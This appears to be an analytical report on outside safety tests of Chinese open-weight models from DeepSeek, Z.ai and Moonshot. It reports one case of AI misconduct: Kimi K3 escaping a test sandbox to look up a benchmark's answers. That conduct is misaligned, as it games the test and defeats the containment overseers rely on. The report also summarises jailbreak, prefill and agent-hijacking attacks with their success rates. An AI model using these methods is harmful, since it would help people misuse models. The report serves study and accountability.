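xAI at least published a series of model cards, so outsiders could follow its figures from one Grok model to the next. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals Z.ai and Moonshot AI have published much less about safety, so most of the evidence about what they changed comes from other people's tests of their later models. In those tests, the newer models usually refused plainly harmful requests, which R1 often hadn't. Most of them were still easy to misuse in some other way, and it is hard to show that any of the improvements came from outside findings.

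### What DeepSeek disclosed after R1

DeepSeek published its most detailed safety results, which are for R1, eight months after it released the model. They accompany the version of the R1 paper that the journal Nature published on 17 September 2025 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). In these results, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbroken questions.

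DeepSeek knew how outsiders were judging the model, because it tried to explain R1's poor score on HarmBench, the set of requests that Cisco had used. Cisco's finding had also reached Chinese researchers within weeks of its publication; *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* cited it in February 2025. But peer review may have prompted the safety report as much as Cisco did, because a journal's referees can ask for missing results. CAISI published its evaluation 13 days after the Nature paper, so that evaluation can't have prompted the report.

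DeepSeek released its next flagship, V4, on 24 April 2026 without a similar report, which suggests that outside criticism had not changed its habits. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on the model's design, its training and its performance on benchmarks, Chinese writing, search and office work, but none on safety. DeepSeek says it first trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Its examples of these fields don't include harmlessness. *Limitations & Safety* (2026), a web guide to the technical report, also found no account of safety data, refusal training or red-teaming.

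DeepSeek also published a model card for V4, which describes the model's design, licence, intended uses and training data (DeepSeek, 2026). The only risks the company discusses in it concern privacy and intellectual property, such as how it tries to remove personal information from the training data. The card contains no results for refusals, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, and mentions no outside tester. DeepSeek may have tested V4 privately, but it has published less about V4's safety than it eventually did about R1's, even though CAISI had criticised its models in between.

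### V4 Pro's refusals and an old jailbreak

*Limitations & Safety* advised readers to assume that V4 had R1's weaknesses until someone showed otherwise. FAR.AI published the first detailed evidence on 11 May, 17 days after V4's release. It had tested V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

When Struppek and colleagues asked plainly, V4 Pro refused every time. The nearest earlier figure comes from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, in which 46% of R1's answers about chemical and biological weapons and drugs were harmful. The requests and graders differed, but those differences probably don't explain a fall from 46% to zero. DeepSeek had very probably improved the model's default refusals on the most dangerous subjects. FAR.AI didn't test misinformation, R1's worst subject in *Thoughtology*, so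 V4 Pro may not have improved as much there.

The researchers then tried three attacks, none of which required expertise in machine learning.

| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for V3.2, reused unchanged | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Writing the start of the model's answer (prefill) | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

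In every subject, each attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. FAR.AI doesn't give the number of requests, but a rate of 99.6% suggests at least about 220, since a single failure in a smaller test would have lowered the rate further. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the usual objection that jailbreaks make a model's answers useless doesn't apply.

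A model trained mainly to recognize what harmful requests normally look like can refuse every plain one and accept almost every disguised one. In a prefill attack, the attacker instead writes the start of the model's answer so that it begins cooperatively. Because a language model continues text, it will most likely keep cooperating. Refusal training that covers only the first words of an answer doesn't help after that point.

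Ying and colleagues had similarly concluded in March 2025 that DeepSeek's models coped well with direct harmful requests but were "brittle" under jailbreaks. They suggested that the safety training might suit only explicit threats. Their conclusion about direct requests was too generous to R1, which gave unsafe answers to 62% of such requests in their own English tests. The description fits V4 Pro much better.

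FAR.AI sent its requests through DeepSeek's official API, so critics can't object that it bypassed the company's own service, as they could with CAISI's tests. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, a filter stopped nearly all the unsafe answers to jailbroken questions. A year later, either the API had no such filter or the filter missed almost all unsafe answers.

DeepSeek also has less excuse for the old jailbreak still working, because the tests used the API. The company can't repair copies of V3.2 that people have downloaded, but it could have blocked a publicly known attack on its own service at any time, and it could have trained V4 to resist the attack before release. FAR.AI concludes that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to deal with this weakness. DeepSeek may not have tried public jailbreaks on the new model, or it may have tried them and then released V4 anyway or failed to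 find a fix. Blocking this one attack wouldn't have made V4 Pro secure, because the other two worked almost as well.

According to NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model through its own service, DeepSeek released a new V4 Pro checkpoint on 13 August, three months after FAR.AI's report. DeepSeek could have repaired the weakness in that version, but the release alone doesn't show that it did.

### GLM-5.2

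Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Its earlier model, GLM-4.5, had scored close to zero in SPLX's security and safety tests without a system prompt. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to attack, at least with the methods it tried.

In the hijacking test, the model worked as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI chose four tasks an attacker might want done and hid the instructions for each in an email, a calendar event or a document, making 12 combinations of task and hiding place. For each model and combination, it tried 31 publicly available attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best, and measured that attack on another set. This let the attacker use the best attack for each case, while the second set kept attacks that had succeeded by chance from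 inflating the results. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

NIST published these results on 17 July, along with a harder test in which software kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. The harder test covered only one task for the attacker and one place to hide the attack, so CAISI reasonably says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

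CAISI also sent the model 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

For each request, CAISI had a list of keywords that a detailed answer would contain, and it measured the percentage that appeared in the model's response. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed by this measure, so an attacker who got past a refusal might have gained little. But the measure is crude. An answer can contain all the keywords and still be wrong, and CAISI says its biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. An answer with few keywords can also be useful, since one correct detail may be all that somebody needs.

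By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI let each model exchange up to 300 messages per task and recorded when it began to refuse. A model that refuses up to about 31% of such tasks could plausibly refuse none of the ten, but either way GLM-5.2's safeguards weren't much of an obstacle.

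These tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. Refusing all of it would make the model less useful to defenders, so Z.ai may have allowed it on purpose. Criminals can take advantage of this by not mentioning their purpose. The 30 openly malicious requests therefore tested the model only against attackers who state their intent.

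GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, with or without a jailbreak. Part of the difference may come from the American companies' filters, which were switched on. A comparison with other Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, is fairer because CAISI tested all of them without added filters. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the biology questions than those models did, and it appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks.

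CAISI put its jailbreaks in the prompt, and its report doesn't describe trying prefill. GLM-5.2's results therefore don't show that it would have resisted all three attacks that beat V4 Pro.

### Kimi K3 and the timing of its test

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to the public on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This was a post-release evaluation, but it appeared four days before the deadline for publishing the weights, the one step Moonshot couldn't reverse. If the institutes had found something alarming, the company could still have kept the weights private.

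The testers' results were mostly reassuring. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 achieved the benchmark's most serious outcome, an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the target, on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models averaged 20. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model that achieved this on 10% of such tasks would have only about a 1% chance of getting none out of 41.

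The institutes also let K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the network had no defenders and that setting off alerts carried no penalty. The institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

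These scores measure ability, and a low score doesn't mean that K3 refused. The institutes report that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. The American models they compared it with had their system-level safeguards turned off, so the 76.2% doesn't reflect what an ordinary customer could get from them. The comparison is fair as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show which model would be easier to misuse.

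Moonshot went ahead with the release. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that another company was hosting the official weights by 10 August. The assessment gave Moonshot little reason to hold back, since several publicly available closed models were much better at hacking. But K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, so publishing K3's weights probably did increase what people could do with a model they controlled completely.

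### K3.1 Pro: less hacking data, but an easy jailbreak

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, with the weights to follow by 4 November. This time it tried to limit the model's hacking ability. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and its reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep general coding skills. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

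Removing hacking skills is a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away a refusal but would have to teach the model a skill it doesn't have. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and gave both versions its own test of exploiting real software flaws, which shows directly how much skill the cuts removed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

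| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3. This may partly explain the result, because removing data from the later training wouldn't erase what K3 had already learned. Skill at ordinary programming also helps with exploits.

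Even so, the cuts moved the released model from above V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, to below it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim if the company meant only to avoid setting a new record among open models. The cuts do much less to address concerns about the total hacking ability that anyone can download. The reassuring assessment of K3 was out of date within three months.

FAR.AI tested K3.1 Pro's refusals and published the results on 9 November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the start of its answer, using the same short text each time.

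This general kind of attack had succeeded against V4 Pro 99.6% of the time in May. Moonshot had more than five months to read about that result and try the attack on its own model. A company can restrict prefill on a service it runs, but people who run the weights themselves control all the text the model receives, so the protection would have to come from the model's training. K3.1 Pro's training evidently didn't provide much.

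FAR.AI's figures also show that Moonshot's cuts to hacking data didn't make K3.1 Pro refuse to help with cyberattacks, though they may limit how good that help is. The cuts also can't affect what the model knows about chemistry or biology.

### What the developers were told

None of the documents above describes external safety testing before a model's release. In each case, the outside testers published their results after the model was available to the public.

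| Model | Public release | Outside results | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 24 April | 11 May | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 17 July | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 9 November | 17 |

There is little sign that the testers and developers worked together. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Its report draws on Z.ai's public claims about the model but mentions no contact with the company. It also notes that Z.ai had published no results of its own for safeguards or agent security. The assessment of K3 doesn't say whether Moonshot cooperated.

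FAR.AI says it tells developers about vulnerabilities they can patch and shares the rest publicly. It doesn't say in its report on V4 Pro whether it told DeepSeek, which could have used the warning to add protection to the API that FAR.AI was testing. The old jailbreak was already public, so DeepSeek could have found it without FAR.AI.

Agarwal's audit of K3 covered jailbreaks, honesty and dangerous knowledge, among other things, and compared Moonshot's filtered service with unfiltered weights on another host. He offered Moonshot a right of reply on 6 August and published four days later, before the company had responded. Four days is a short time to check such a broad audit, so the lack of a reply by then means little.

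The clearest case of a Chinese developer acting on a report is still from early 2025, when DeepSeek fixed a flaw after researchers told it they had extracted its system prompt. This shows that DeepSeek could respond to a specific report. But the flaw was in a service the company ran and was probably easy to fix, while training a model to withstand jailbreaks is much harder.

### Learning from outsiders, or other reasons

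If a developer had learned from outside findings, its later models should improve on the specific weaknesses outsiders had criticised and resist attacks that were already public. The evidence of this is weak for Z.ai, mixed for DeepSeek and somewhat stronger for Moonshot.

GLM-5.2 improved on some of the weaknesses testers had found in other Chinese models. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 nine months later, and the best public attacks couldn't hijack it. But Z.ai had a commercial reason to do this work regardless of CAISI's report, because businesses won't want an agent that outsiders can control. It had less to gain from making the model refuse biology questions, and GLM-5.2 did less well at that. Z.ai may have acted on only some of the testers' findings, or it may simply have built what customers wanted, but it hasn't published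 an explanation.

V4 Pro refuses harmful requests more reliably than R1, which was criticized for often answering them even when they were undisguised. DeepSeek may have been responding to that criticism or to the embarrassment it caused. It also had a domestic reason to improve refusals, since companies that offer AI services in China have to take the country's security requirements into account. Refusals could also have improved without outside pressure if DeepSeek fixed the scoring flaws that had kept R1's harmlessness training short. The V4 report doesn't describe any safety training, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

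V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro both handle plain harmful requests almost perfectly but have almost no resistance to a simple attack. One possible reason is that plain requests are the easiest thing to test, and many public safety tests begin with them. A developer can improve its score on such a test without making misuse much harder. If that happened here, outside testing did influence the developers, but it led them to improve their scores rather than prevent misuse.

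Some American models are also weakly protected against jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were both cheap to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the most secure of the four cost more than a hundred times as much to break as the least secure. Open weights don't explain the two failures, since Google and xAI ran the models themselves. How much a company chooses to spend on safeguards seems to matter more than its country, and GLM-5.2's lead over other Chinese models also suggests this.

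Moonshot's removal of hacking data is the most deliberate safety measure any of the three companies has described. The timing is consistent with outside influence. In July the two institutes reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In August, Constantin reports, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox, meant to keep it off the internet, to look up a benchmark's answers. By October Moonshot had retrained the model with less hacking material. It reduced the model's ability instead of adding the refusals that the institutes' finding might suggest, but for open weights that was arguably the better response.

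Moonshot may have had other reasons for the cuts. In mid-October China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The cuts would look prudent under such rules, but the draft rules appeared only about a week before K3.1 Pro, and by then Moonshot had trained the model both with and without the cuts. The draft can therefore explain the decision only if Moonshot knew it was coming. Moonshot may also have been responding to pressure from Washington. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to avoid looking dangerous as well. Moonshot may also have shared the growing general fear of AI hacking.

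The reported statements don't attribute the decision to the institutes, so a direct link is unproven. Outside scrutiny of K3 probably contributed, since it concerned the same ability, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, and the scrutiny came early enough to affect the training. There is no comparable case for the jailbreaks. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a weakness that people had publicly demonstrated in its previous model, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro with a weakness that FAR.AI had reported in V4 Pro.
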